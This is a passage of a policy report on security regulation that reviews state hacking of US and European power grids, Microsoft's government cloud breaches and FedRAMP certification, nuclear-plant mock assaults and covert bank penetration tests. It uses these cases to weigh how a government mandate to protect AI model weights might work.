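In August 2019 GAO, the congressional auditor, found that the standards did not fully cover NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the federal government's guidance on protecting critical infrastructure. It also found that FERC had approved the thresholds without evaluating the risk of a coordinated attack on many dispersed sites. In March 2021 GAO reported that remote access and links to business networks were making local distribution networks, which the standards do not cover, more vulnerable. It also said that the Energy Department gave these networks too little attention in its plans.

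### Intrusions into the US grid

The Dragonfly campaign is the best-documented attempt by a foreign state to get into US power companies. Dragonfly is one name for a hacking group that US prosecutors have linked to Russia's security service, the FSB. The group first broke into small suppliers and the websites of trade publications, which had weaker defences than the utilities. It used these to send convincing emails and steal passwords, then logged in to energy companies' business networks and copied files about the control systems. According to a 2022 indictment, the emails went to more than 3,300 people at over 500 companies and organisations in the United States and abroad. The hackers reached the business network of one victim, the operator of the Wolf Creek nuclear plant in Kansas.

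US officials later said that the one control system the group had entered belonged to a generator too small to affect the wider grid. The separation between business and control networks, which the CIP standards require at larger sites, may have helped contain the intrusions. But the group was also collecting information for later use, and officials could describe only what they had detected.

The first publicly known cyberattack to disrupt US grid operations took place on 5 March 2019. An attacker exploited a known flaw to make firewalls restart repeatedly at a control centre and several generation sites in the western United States. Over about ten hours, operators lost contact with the sites for periods of less than five minutes, but power kept flowing. Journalists later identified the affected company as sPower, a wind and solar operator.

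The manufacturer had already released a patch, but the company had not installed it. NERC describes the control centre and the sites as low impact, so the 35-day patching rule did not apply to them. This is fairly direct evidence of a gap in the rule's scope, since a company following the rule for larger sites would have had to deal with the flaw or write a plan for it.

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, was inside the network of a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for more than 300 days in 2023. The utility learned of it that November, when the FBI called. Dragos, which helped with the investigation, found that the group had been looking for information about operating procedures and the grid's layout. The utility distributes electricity to two towns, and federal law excludes its local distribution system from the CIP standards.

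In February 2024 US agencies warned that Volt Typhoon was positioning itself to disrupt American infrastructure in a crisis or war, and that it had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The group's choice of a small utility makes little sense as ordinary espionage, but a group planning disruption could use one to practise, to learn about its larger neighbours, or as one of many targets to hit together.

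Differences in disclosure partly explain why the companies known to have been hacked in these cases were outside the rules or subject to the lightest ones. Littleton chose to discuss its intrusion publicly, while FERC and NERC keep much of their information about larger utilities confidential. Regulated companies have also been exposed to attack. In 2021 NERC said that about a quarter of the roughly 1,500 utilities that shared data with it had installed a version of SolarWinds network software in which Russian intelligence had hidden a backdoor.

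In August 2025 the FBI warned that the FSB unit behind Dragonfly had copied the configuration files of thousands of network devices at US organisations in critical infrastructure sectors. The weaknesses the hackers exploited included a flaw in Cisco equipment that Cisco had released a patch for in 2018.

### Attacks in Ukraine and Poland

On 23 December 2015, Russian state hackers used access they had gained months earlier to cut power for several hours to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies in Ukraine. They had entered the companies' business networks through emails with infected attachments, then stolen passwords for remote access, which did not require two-factor login. On the day of the attack, they took control of operators' computers and opened circuit breakers one after another. They also damaged equipment the companies used to control substations remotely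 and flooded a call centre with fake calls so that customers could not report the outage. Engineers restored power by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

The attack of 17 December 2016 was smaller in effect but technically more ambitious. It hit a single high-voltage transmission substation near Kyiv and cut power to part of the city for about an hour. Instead of operating the controls by hand, the hackers used malicious software, known as Industroyer or CrashOverride, that could send commands to grid equipment using the equipment's own communication protocols. Dragos later found that the hackers had also tried and failed to disable protective devices, which could have led to physical damage when engineers restored the power.

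The CIP standards would apply very differently to the two attacks if they happened in the United States. The standards require two-factor login for remote access to medium- and high-impact systems, which would have hindered the method used in 2015. But that attack hit local distributors, and the standards largely don't cover their US equivalents. The standards do cover the high-voltage network, which includes substations like the one near Kyiv. Passwords and patches would have been only a partial defense there, because the hackers had been inside the network long enough to prepare software for its equipment. The operator would also have needed to detect them, and no US utility has to comply with the CIP rule on monitoring traffic inside the network until October 2028.

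On 29 December 2025, hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with a plant that heats homes for almost half a million people. According to CERT Polska, the national response team, they entered the wind and solar sites through internet-facing devices that did not require two-factor login. They damaged controllers, which cut off grid operators' contact with the sites, but electricity and heat kept flowing. CERT Polska linked the servers used in the attack to Dragonfly, while the security firms ESET and Dragos pointed to the group behind the Ukrainian blackouts.

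This was close to the attack GAO had described in 2019, in which many small targets are hit at once. Many comparable US sites would be rated low impact or be too small for the standards to cover. NERC planned to register more of them from May 2026, including wind and solar sites of 20 megavolt-amperes or more that feed into lines of at least 60 kilovolts.

### Do the rules explain the absence of a blackout?

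No cyberattack is publicly known to have caused an outage on the US high-voltage grid, where the CIP standards have been in force since 2008. This is weak evidence that the standards work, because the record would likely be the same even if they had achieved little. A foreign government has strong reasons not to black out an American city in peacetime, since the United States could retaliate, possibly with force. Both attacks on Ukraine's grid took place during an armed conflict with Russia.

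Volt Typhoon's behaviour fits this explanation well. If the group wants access for a future war, a blackout today would waste it, because the utilities would find and close the way in. The years without an outage may also have been years of successful intrusion. Littleton did not discover its intruders by itself, and nobody outside the attackers' own service can count the networks where they remain hidden.

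Europe offers a rough comparison. The European Union adopted a cybersecurity code for the electricity grid only in 2024, 16 years after the first CIP standards took effect, although it had imposed more general security duties from 2016 and some countries had their own rules. No cyberattack is known to have caused a large blackout in the EU either. The attack in Poland showed that attackers were willing to try, and it didn't cause a large blackout partly because of the methods they used and because the grid could run without remote control.

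The better argument for the standards is that two-factor login, prompt patching and separated networks would each have blocked or slowed at least one of the intrusions described here. A utility that adopted these measures because of the standards is almost certainly harder to break into than it was in 2008. It is unknown how much harder, or whether the utility could keep out a determined state.

No published study appears to have measured the standards' effect on break-ins or outages. Mitch and colleagues found the same lack of performance data across the regimes they compared. Because the grid standards use fixed thresholds, researchers could run a reasonable test by comparing intrusions at sites just above 1,500 megawatts with those at similar sites just below, where different rules apply. They would need incident records that the companies and regulators keep confidential, and those records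 would still omit undetected intrusions.

A mandate to protect model weights would be even harder to judge by its results, and a regulator that heard of no thefts for ten years would have even less reason for confidence than FERC has about the grid. Everyone notices a blackout, but a developer may not notice that its weights have been copied, because the originals stay in place. Attackers also have less reason to hold back. A state that has broken into a power company can wait for a war before using its access, but one that has broken into an AI developer gains by copying the weights immediately and keeping the theft secret.

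## State intrusions into Microsoft's government-certified cloud

Microsoft resembles a frontier AI developer more than any other company under US security rules. It is rich, employs thousands of security specialists and sells its services over the internet. Federal officials have certified its cloud products since 2013. In 2023, Chinese state hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior US officials. Microsoft had not noticed the theft, and nine months after learning of it still could not explain how it happened.

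### How a cloud service gets authorised

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) began in 2011 so that agencies would not each have to vet the same cloud service. It is run by the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing. Its requirements come from NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of controls for the government's own systems. The strictest tier, High, requires about 410 controls.

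Until the redesign of 2026, a service usually went through five steps:

1. The company wrote a system security plan, which described the service and how it met each control.
2. It hired an accredited assessment firm to test the controls and write a report.
3. An agency that wanted the service reviewed the plan and the report, and accepted the remaining risk.
4. FedRAMP's office reviewed the package and authorised the service, so that other agencies could reuse the work.
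5. The company scanned for vulnerabilities every month, reported on its fixes, and paid for a new assessment every year. FedRAMP called this continuous monitoring.

A former GSA official told the nonprofit news organisation ProPublica that letting companies pay their own assessors was like letting a restaurant hire its own health inspector. The GSA denies that this arrangement creates an inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors.

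The plan also defines a boundary around the systems that make up the service. The assessor tests the systems inside it, but hackers can start an attack anywhere in the company, including outside the boundary.

### The stolen signing key

In May 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major hacks for the Department of Homeland Security, found that the group had entered accounts at 22 organisations, along with 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the Commerce Secretary, the US ambassador to China and a member of Congress. The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and took about 60,000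 emails from the State Department alone. According to ProPublica, the government product they breached, GCC, had FedRAMP authorisation.

When a user logs in, Microsoft's login service issues a token that the email service accepts as proof of identity. The login service signs each token with a secret key, and the email service checks the signature. Anyone who holds the key can make a valid token for any account it covers without logging in, so the hackers did not need anyone's password, and two-factor login could not stop them.

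Microsoft had created this key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. The company had automated key replacement for business accounts but still replaced consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them in 2021 after a major outage linked to the manual process.

A consumer key should not have worked on government mailboxes. But Microsoft had started listing the valid keys for both kinds of account in one place without properly updating the software that was supposed to tell them apart, so Exchange Online also accepted the consumer key for business and government accounts. With the key and this flaw, the hackers could open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

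| Safeguard | Condition in May 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Regular replacement of consumer signing keys | Absent since 2021 | A seven-year-old key still worked |
| Alerts about old keys | Absent | Staff got no automatic warning |
| Separation of consumer and business keys | Present but ineffective | The key opened government mailboxes |
| A check that Microsoft had issued each token | Absent | The email service accepted forged tokens |
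| A detailed log of mailbox access | Present, but only for customers who paid extra | Few victims could have noticed |

The State Department had paid for the log, and its security team had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert went off several times on 16 June. It had produced false alarms before and the activity could have been normal, but the team investigated and called Microsoft the same day. Microsoft at first assumed that the hackers had either stolen ordinary logins or infected devices, and took ten days to realise that they were forging tokens. The Commerce Department, which had not bought the log, learned of its breach from Microsoft a week after State's call and could not fully reconstruct what the hackers had done.

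An AI developer could not expect its customers to help in this way, because they would see nothing unusual when someone copied the weights.

### Why the board called it preventable

Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the hackers got the key, including an insider and a quantum computer. Its leading theory is that they took it during an earlier intrusion, in 2021. Microsoft had bought a networking company in 2020, and Storm-0558 had probably already compromised the laptop of one of that company's engineers. Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate login, which the hackers used to enter its network and look for information about its identity systems. Microsoft has no direct evidence that they took the key then, and it lacked the logs to find out.

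Microsoft was more confident in public. In September 2023 it published a blog post saying the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. It soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It told the board so in November but did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions. Microsoft had told the board that the errors were "not material". The board disagreed, because customers who believed Microsoft had found the cause would also have believed it had fixed the problem.

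The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred". Microsoft's competitors already used the controls it lacked, so the board's conclusion did not rest on hindsight alone. Google records many of the tokens it issues and checks new requests against that record, so a forged token would fail. Amazon's system signs each request so that the signature authorises only that action. Google had rebuilt its defences after a 2009 attack that its researchers link to the same hackers. Microsoft also knew of that attack, and the board judged that its corporate culture gave security too low a priority.

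The intrusion was preventable only in the sense that this particular method could have been blocked. As soon as Microsoft cancelled the key, the hackers tried to get back into the same mailboxes with phishing emails. Better key management would not have made them give up, but it would have made their work harder and probably reduced how much they took.

The certification requirements were also at fault. The board found that the government's rules did not consistently require sound practices for managing keys or issuing tokens, so a company could honestly pass its assessment and still have the weaknesses that mattered most here. The consumer login system was probably outside the boundary of the government service, since no agency was buying it. The power grid's first standard for monitoring internal networks likewise left out login servers.

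### The Russian intrusion through a test account

In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, had broken into its corporate email. By Microsoft's account, they began in late November 2023 by trying common passwords on many accounts, and one worked on an old test account that had no two-factor login. From there they took over an old test application that still had extensive permissions in Microsoft's corporate network, and used it to give themselves access to mailboxes. They read the email of senior leaders and of security and legal staff, at first searching for what Microsoft knew about the hackers themselves. Microsoft detected them on 12 January, about seven weeks after they started.

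In March, Microsoft added that the hackers had accessed some of its source code and internal systems. In April, CISA ordered federal agencies to respond to the breach because the stolen emails included their correspondence with Microsoft, some of which contained login details.

The missing control is one of the most basic in any security standard, and Microsoft sells it to its own customers. FedRAMP's assessors would have had little reason to check for it on a forgotten test account, which is not part of the government cloud, but the hackers still obtained information they could use against government customers. AI developers constantly create test accounts and experimental systems, which strengthens the case for the "rule out" approach that Assante recommended to utilities.

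### Engineers in China and their "digital escorts"

In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that engineers in China had helped maintain the Pentagon's Microsoft cloud for nearly a decade. Pentagon rules allowed only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents to handle the data, which was sensitive but unclassified. Microsoft considered it too expensive to hire enough Americans with the right skills. Instead, it used US workers with security clearances, called "digital escorts", to enter the foreign engineers' commands for them.

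An engineer in China would take on a repair, meet the escort on a video call and send the commands, which the escort pasted into the government system. One contractor advertised the escort job from $18 an hour, with a security clearance as the main requirement and technical skills as "nice to have". "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort said. A former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the arrangement agreed that an escort would not know if a file labelled as a repair did something harmful.

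Microsoft answered that foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, that escorts received training, and that an internal review checked requests. A former vice president said activity logs could also reveal problems. Those logs might have helped afterward, but the escort was supposed to stop a harmful command before it ran. Escorts were in place but ineffective against a skilled engineer working for Chinese intelligence. NIST had already recommended technically qualified escorts for maintenance inside government offices.

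Microsoft also said that it had disclosed the practice and that the government had approved it. ProPublica later obtained the security plan that Microsoft submitted in February 2025. Microsoft explained in a section headed "Escorted Access", about two-thirds of the way through the 125-page plan, that a screened operator would accompany unscreened staff. It did not state in the plan that some of those staff were foreigners in other countries, and it did not mention China. The Pentagon's IT agency accepted the plan. When reporters first asked about the escorts, the agency's spokesperson could not find anyone there who had heard of them.

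The assessor was no better a safeguard. Microsoft said it had shown the escort process to Kratos, the firm it paid for its assessments, but not directly to federal officials. Kratos said its job was to determine "if security controls are documented accurately", and did not answer when asked whether its assessors knew the unscreened staff could be foreign. John Sherman, a former Pentagon chief information officer, blamed the failure to ask the company "the perfect question". But the Pentagon already had a citizenship rule, and an official who read the section needed only to ask who the unscreened staff were.

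Publicity led to changes faster than certification had. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on Pentagon systems within days. In August the Pentagon sent Microsoft a letter of concern about a "breach of trust" and opened an investigation, ProPublica reported. New Pentagon rules in September banned personnel from adversarial countries, required escorts to understand the technology they supervise, and required logs that identify both the escort and the person escorted and record each command (ProPublica, September 2025). Congress then put the ban on China-based personnel into law in a defence act that the president signed on 18 December.

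There is no public evidence that any of the engineers spied or caused damage. In a 2026 podcast, ProPublica reported that the Pentagon would not say whether its investigation had found anything. According to ProPublica, foreign engineers had also worked under escort on GCC, the product involved in the 2023 intrusion, and parts of the Justice Department and other civilian agencies used GCC.

The same failure could undermine a rule that two people must approve any access to model weights. If the second person can't understand the first person's code, the second approval adds little security.

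### An authorisation the reviewers did not believe in

FedRAMP had its own doubts about GCC High, another Microsoft product, meant for more sensitive data. After the Justice Department approved GCC High in early 2020 and began using it, FedRAMP's office started the final review. ProPublica reconstructed what followed from internal records and interviews.

The reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moved between servers and where Microsoft encrypted it. Microsoft said this was too difficult for the whole product, so the two sides agreed to begin with email, but they never got further. After three years, 18 technical sessions and 480 hours of review, FedRAMP's interim director ended the process in October 2023 and told Microsoft to start again if it still wanted authorisation.

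Microsoft and the Justice Department's chief information officer objected, and a new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team. That team finished reviewing two of the product's many services. It found fundamental problems with scanning for vulnerabilities and fixing them on time, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorised the product on 26 December 2024, with continuing oversight, and warned agencies of unknown risks in a cover report. According to the reviewers' summary, it did so because refusal would have affected agencies that already used the product.

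Microsoft says that it provided comprehensive documentation, fixed problems where possible and never received the second team's findings. Its representative in the talks, John Bergin, said that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, so there was "always something missing". His complaint about the vague requirement is fair, but FedRAMP had given Microsoft a template, and FedRAMP team members said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this level of detail.

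Outsiders cannot tell whether a control was missing. Microsoft may have encrypted the data properly at every step, but the reviewers could not confirm that it had. The certificate that agencies relied on did not show this, so anyone who did not read the cover report would have missed it.

A former reviewer said that the paid assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately told FedRAMP they could not get the information they needed from Microsoft. Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to pass on criticism confidentially if they were unwilling to put it in their official reports. This got some useful warnings to the government, but if assessors will give their real opinions only in private, FedRAMP has little reason to trust their official reports.

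Missing information, rather than staff shortages, held FedRAMP back. The first review took 480 hours over three years, about 12 weeks of work for one person. By the time FedRAMP was ready to refuse authorisation, the government depended on GCC High. Defence contractors had bought it too, because the Pentagon required them to use cloud services that met FedRAMP's standards and Microsoft marketed GCC High as meeting them. RAND's proposal for a FedRAMP-style authorisation of AI developers would face the same problem if agencies could adopt a model while its review continued.

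### Microsoft's reforms

Microsoft announced a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, a few weeks before the Russian hackers got into the test account. After the board's report, Microsoft told employees to put security ahead of new features and tied part of senior executives' pay to security. Its president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for the failures before Congress in June 2024. The company also gave federal agencies the detailed mailbox log at no extra charge.

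In September 2024 Microsoft reported that it stored its signing keys in dedicated hardware and replaced them automatically. It had also deleted 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants, which are separate customer environments where old accounts can remain unnoticed. These changes are more convincing than a general promise because they address the specific failures in both intrusions. Rob Joyce, a board member who had led cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, wrote in April 2024 that he had seen "significant effort" by the company to improve its foundations (Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*).

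The figures still come from Microsoft itself. The board had recommended that CISA check each year which of the recommended controls the major cloud companies used and publish the results, including any refusals to answer. A follow-up by the board itself became unlikely in January 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members during an investigation of Chinese intrusions into US phone companies.

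### FedRAMP's redesign

FedRAMP changed for reasons that went beyond Microsoft. Congress had put the programme into law in 2022, and in a July 2024 memo the White House told it to focus on the most serious threats, authorise more services and automate its work. In early 2025 it began a redesign called FedRAMP 20x, described in its *Updating to 2026 Rules*. Around the same time, the Trump administration cut FedRAMP's staff to roughly two dozen and its budget to $10 million a year.

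The new rules took effect for new 20x certifications on 4 July 2026. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* sets out the main differences:

- A "certification" replaces the authorisation, and four classes, A to D, replace the Low, Moderate and High tiers.
- A record of the company's security decisions replaces the system security plan. Companies must supply it in a form that computers can read, and draw on live data where possible.
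- A list of weaknesses that the company has accepted replaces its plans for fixing them, because companies mostly used the plans to put off repairs.
- Companies choose many of the specific settings within each control that FedRAMP used to choose for them.

FedRAMP will stop accepting new applicants under the old rules in June 2027, and existing certificates will last until at least the end of 2028. Companies must also report on their certification every quarter and give notice of some incidents within as little as 15 minutes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

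Live data would improve on written plans. A program that lists every active signing key and its age would have found the 2016 key in seconds, if the rules had required such a program and had covered the consumer system. FedRAMP also intends to revise its rules every year, which could let it respond to a new kind of attack much sooner than the power grid's regulators can. The 15-minute reporting deadline is less useful against a state-level attacker, because a company can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed, and in 2023 Microsoft learned of the intrusion from a customer.

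The added discretion is riskier because a cloud company may choose settings that suit its budget, just as utilities used their discretion to decide that they owned almost nothing critical. The GSA now says that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide. However, ProPublica found that agencies often lack the staff for a thorough review. If neither the agency nor FedRAMP does one, the decision depends on the company's own claims and the report of an assessor the company pays.

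AI companies are already using the new route. FedRAMP opened it to Class B and C applicants on 31 August 2026, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). By early November, the AI search company Perplexity had become the first to complete the full process at Class C, which is roughly equivalent to the old Moderate tier (Will, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, 2026). The certification covers the protection of federal customers' data in Perplexity's service, not the security of model weights.

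## Nuclear plants and banks: regimes that test defences with staged attacks

Checks on defence contractors, utilities and cloud companies rely mainly on documents, interviews and samples. The regulators of US nuclear plants and large European banks also test the organisations they supervise with staged attacks. About every three years, mock attackers raid each nuclear plant with laser-equipped guns. At the banks, hackers spend months trying to break into live systems, and most of the security staff do not know about the test.

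### The attacker a nuclear plant must defeat

Security at US nuclear plants starts from a description of the attacker, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls the design basis threat. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* explains that it sets out the characteristics, equipment and tactics of the force a plant must be able to defeat. The details are secret. Power plants must stop attackers from sabotaging the reactor or its spent fuel. Two factories that process highly enriched uranium, in Virginia and Tennessee, must also prevent theft, which makes their task closer to an AI developer's.

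Inspections are more useful when the rules define an attacker. An NRC inspector can assess whether a plant's guards would defeat that attacker. The 110 requirements for defence contractors do not define one, so an assessor can only check whether each requirement is in place. A rule on model weights could use RAND's attacker classes to define the attacker.

Plants have an interest in how strong an attacker the NRC assumes, because defending against a stronger one costs more. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, recounts that the NRC assumed a larger attacking force after the 2001 terrorist attacks, despite industry objections to the cost. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and is a long-standing critic of the NRC. GAO reached a similar view in 2006, finding that NRC staff had removed some weapons from a draft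 description of the attacker after the industry objected. This made it look as if what was feasible to defend against had counted for more than the threat.

The NRC also stations inspectors permanently at the plants, and it intends to keep at least two at every operating reactor, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). These resident inspectors see the plant on ordinary days, which a visiting auditor cannot. But they mostly watch reactor safety and can miss security failings. In 2007 a guard at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania filmed colleagues asleep on duty, and the NRC learned of the video from a television reporter.

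### One mock assault, step by step

The NRC describes an inspection that takes two weeks on site, with a gap between them:

1. In the planning week, inspectors tour the plant, study its written defence plan and work through possible attacks on a tabletop model. They then write scenarios that target the weaknesses they have found, with advice from active-duty special forces.
2. During the next two weeks (three from 2027), the mock attackers rehearse. The plant prepares the referees and can object that a scenario is unrealistic or goes beyond the design basis threat.
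3. In the exercise week, the attackers try to reach enough safety equipment to cause a meltdown or damage the spent fuel, and pretend to destroy it. One shift of guards fights them with blanks and lasers while another protects the real plant.
4. The inspectors decide whether the defence worked and check that the plant has recorded its mistakes for correction.

A defence is rated "ineffective" if the attackers destroy every target in the chosen set, "marginal" if they destroy only some, and "indeterminate" if something went wrong with the exercise itself.

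By 1998, according to Lyman, 27 of the 57 plants tested had failed to stop the mock attackers, even though their owners had strengthened security beforehand. The industry pressed the NRC to end the programme, and the NRC did so that summer. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the testing team, filed a formal dissent. After he and other dissenters went to the press, the NRC reinstated the tests. Congress made them a legal requirement in 2005.

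Failures are now rare. The NRC counted between zero and two ineffective exercises a year from 2018 to 2024. In 2024 it ran 38 exercises at 19 sites and rated 34 of the exercises effective and four indeterminate. Lyman puts the current failure rate at 5 to 10 percent of plants a year, which matches one or two failures among 19 sites but not 2024, when there were none.

The failure rate fell while the NRC was making the attackers stronger and better trained, so plants have probably become much harder to attack. However, the public cannot check how demanding the scenarios are, and about one in ten exercises in 2024 had no clear result. An exercise can be indeterminate even when the guards win, for example if they use tactics outside the plant's plan.

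The penalty for failing an exercise is light. The NRC can fine a plant or order it to shut down for more serious violations, but a plant that loses an exercise normally receives a "Green" finding, the least serious of four grades, even for a simulated meltdown. The plant must also correct the problem and put temporary protection in place while it works on a permanent fix. The temporary protection probably does more for security than a fine would.

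NRC staff say the exercises still expose weaknesses "not readily observable through security plans". For example, by watching guards move around a site, inspectors have found ways to reduce the risk of guards shooting one another, which can exist even when the written plan gives every guard a sensible position.

### Advance notice and attackers from the industry

Nuclear plants know in advance when a mock attack will take place. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* cites safety and the need to organise two shifts of guards as reasons. Armed guards who mistook an exercise for a real attack could kill someone. But a test with notice measures guards at their most alert, so it would not have caught the sleeping guards at Peach Bottom.

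Guards can also learn too much about a test in advance. In January 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general reported that guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee had seen the attack scenarios before a test in summer 2003. The guards worked for a subsidiary of Wackenhut, a security company. Later in 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, chose Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers for commercial power plants. Wackenhut also guarded about half of those plants, so its attackers would often be testing their own colleagues, and a successful attack would embarrass their employer.

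The NRC responded by requiring a clear separation between attackers and guards. The attackers must now be trained to NRC standards, and military advisers independently assess their performance. This improved on the period before 2001, when the attackers often included the plant's own guards, guards from other plants and members of state police tactical teams. The industry still supplies both current teams, though. The Nuclear Energy Institute manages one, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra manage the other.

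### The 2026 decision to let plants run their own tests

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens in its oversight of reactors. Two months later the Nuclear Energy Institute asked it to stop leading the mock assaults. In the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the agency's staff proposed to keep leading them, with several concessions:

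- Plants could write the detailed scenarios, using targets and tactics that the NRC had chosen.
- The NRC would stop calling exercises effective or ineffective, and a loss would no longer count as a finding.
- A scoring method, which the industry was developing, would limit how complex an attack could be.
- Exercises would no longer include some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entering through narrow unguarded openings.

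The commissioners went further in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), dated 2 April. They accepted the first two changes and decided that the NRC would stop leading the exercises after the current three-year cycle, which began in January 2026. It will then only watch one exercise that the plant runs itself. The staff must present a plan for the change by June 2028.

The staff had a reasonable case against pass-or-fail labels. They said the labels encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios, and that artificial features of an exercise, such as interruptions, could distort its result. The NRC (2026) adds that plants will be able to use their resources better while the agency keeps the power to approve scenarios.

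The loss of independent attackers is harder to justify. The staff's background paper lists three safeguards against conflicts of interest (an independent attacking team, standard laser equipment, and scenarios that the NRC writes) and says that none of them applies when the NRC observes a plant's own exercise. The U.S. Code requires the NRC to "conduct security evaluations" that include these exercises, and to reduce any conflict of interest that could influence the results. Lyman calls the decision "legally dubious", and the NRC would have to argue that observing a plant's exercise counts as conducting an evaluation. The public will also know less, because the annual report to Congress will no longer count failed exercises.

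The NRC is reducing other security inspections too. The staff estimated that their plan would cut inspection time at each site from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170. Resident inspectors will take over some of the security work after limited training. Cybersecurity inspections will take place every three years instead of every two, although they produced 56 of the 121 security findings at power plants in 2024, more than any other area. The staff said there were many findings because the requirements were new, and that compliance had since improved. They also admitted that problems could go undiscovered for longer with less frequent inspections.

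Lyman describes another proposed rule that would narrow the definition of sabotage. An attack that caused a meltdown as severe as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 would not count as sabotage if the expected radiation dose to the public stayed within set limits.

### Why plants need not defend against an enemy state

A plant does not have to defend itself against a foreign government. Under 10 CFR 50.13, an applicant for a reactor licence "is not required to provide for design features or other measures" against military attack or sabotage by an enemy of the United States (NRC, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*).

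The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, adopted the rule in 1967. An opponent of the Turkey Point plant in Florida had argued that its design should account for an attack from Cuba. The commission replied that protecting the country from foreign enemies was the job of the armed forces and other government agencies, and that building reactors to withstand such attacks would be impractical. A federal appeals court upheld the commission's position in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968).

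The exemption is meant to divide the cost of defence according to who can provide it. A utility can hire guards and build barriers, and its customers pay for them through their bills. It cannot run an air force, and it would be wasteful for each plant to buy its own missile defences when taxpayers already fund national ones. The boundary is hard to draw because the rule defines an enemy as "a foreign government or other person", which could include a terrorist group. The NRC handles this by asking what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defeat. It has kept the exemption in its newer licensing rules for reactors, which are republished on the website CustomsMobile.

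An AI mandate could not simply copy this exemption, because state-level attackers are the main reason for such a mandate. The argument about cost still applies. A developer can pay for locks, monitoring and careful hiring, but it cannot know which of its engineers a foreign intelligence service has approached, and it cannot reasonably be expected to repel a military raid. The government would have to cover what the developer cannot. It can do much of this for a nuclear plant from outside, with soldiers, aircraft and the threat of retaliation. Hackers can get around these defences to reach an AI developer, so the government would need to share secret intelligence with the company, vet its staff and perhaps help monitor its networks.

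### Covert hacking tests of banks

The Bank of England and the UK's other financial regulators have run a testing programme called CBEST since 2014. The regulators choose most of the firms to be tested, though a firm can ask for a test, and an incident can lead to one. The European Central Bank created a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. National authorities had carried out more than 100 TIBER tests by April 2023, according to the ECB's *More than 100 TIBER tests conducted* (2023).

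Danmarks Nationalbank, Denmark's central bank, explains that the tests became compulsory for significant financial companies across the EU in January 2025, under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Companies that the authorities select must undergo one at least every three years. The European Commission's detailed rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), cover the most important banks, clearing houses, large exchanges and insurers, and payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year. An authority can excuse a company if its size or risk does not justify a test.

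The British and European tests follow much the same steps. The CBEST times below come from the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*.

| Stage | What happens | CBEST, typical length | EU rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The regulator orders a test. The bank forms a small control team, agrees the targets and hires the testers | 6 weeks | Bank submits the targets within 6 months |
| Intelligence report | An outside firm studies who might attack the bank and how | 10 weeks | Usually about 4 weeks; at least three attack scenarios |
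| Covert attack | Testers carry out the scenarios on live systems | 14 weeks | At least 12 weeks |
| Review and repair plan | The bank studies the results and plans its repairs | 4 weeks | Joint replay within 10 weeks; repair plan within 8 weeks of the authority accepting the reports |

Suppose the intelligence report identifies Scattered Spider, a criminal group that persuades IT helpdesks to reset passwords. A tester might call the bank's helpdesk, pretend to be an employee who has lost a phone, and get a new password. The testers would then use the employee's account to move through the network towards an agreed target, such as a payment system. Only the control team, top management, the testers and the authority know about the test. If a security analyst notices the intrusion, the control team can quietly stop the alarm from spreading and, with the authority's agreement, let the test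 continue.

When the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a login or access to an internal network, so that they can test the next layer of defence. Otherwise they could spend the whole 12 weeks on the outer defences and learn nothing about the ones behind them.

After the attack, the control team tells the defenders what happened. The attackers and defenders write reports and then replay the attack together, comparing each move with what the defenders saw and did. They may also try attacks they could not finish the first time. The bank's repair plan must give the root cause of each weakness, the fix, and who is responsible for it. The authority then issues an attestation, which confirms that the test took place but not that the bank passed it.

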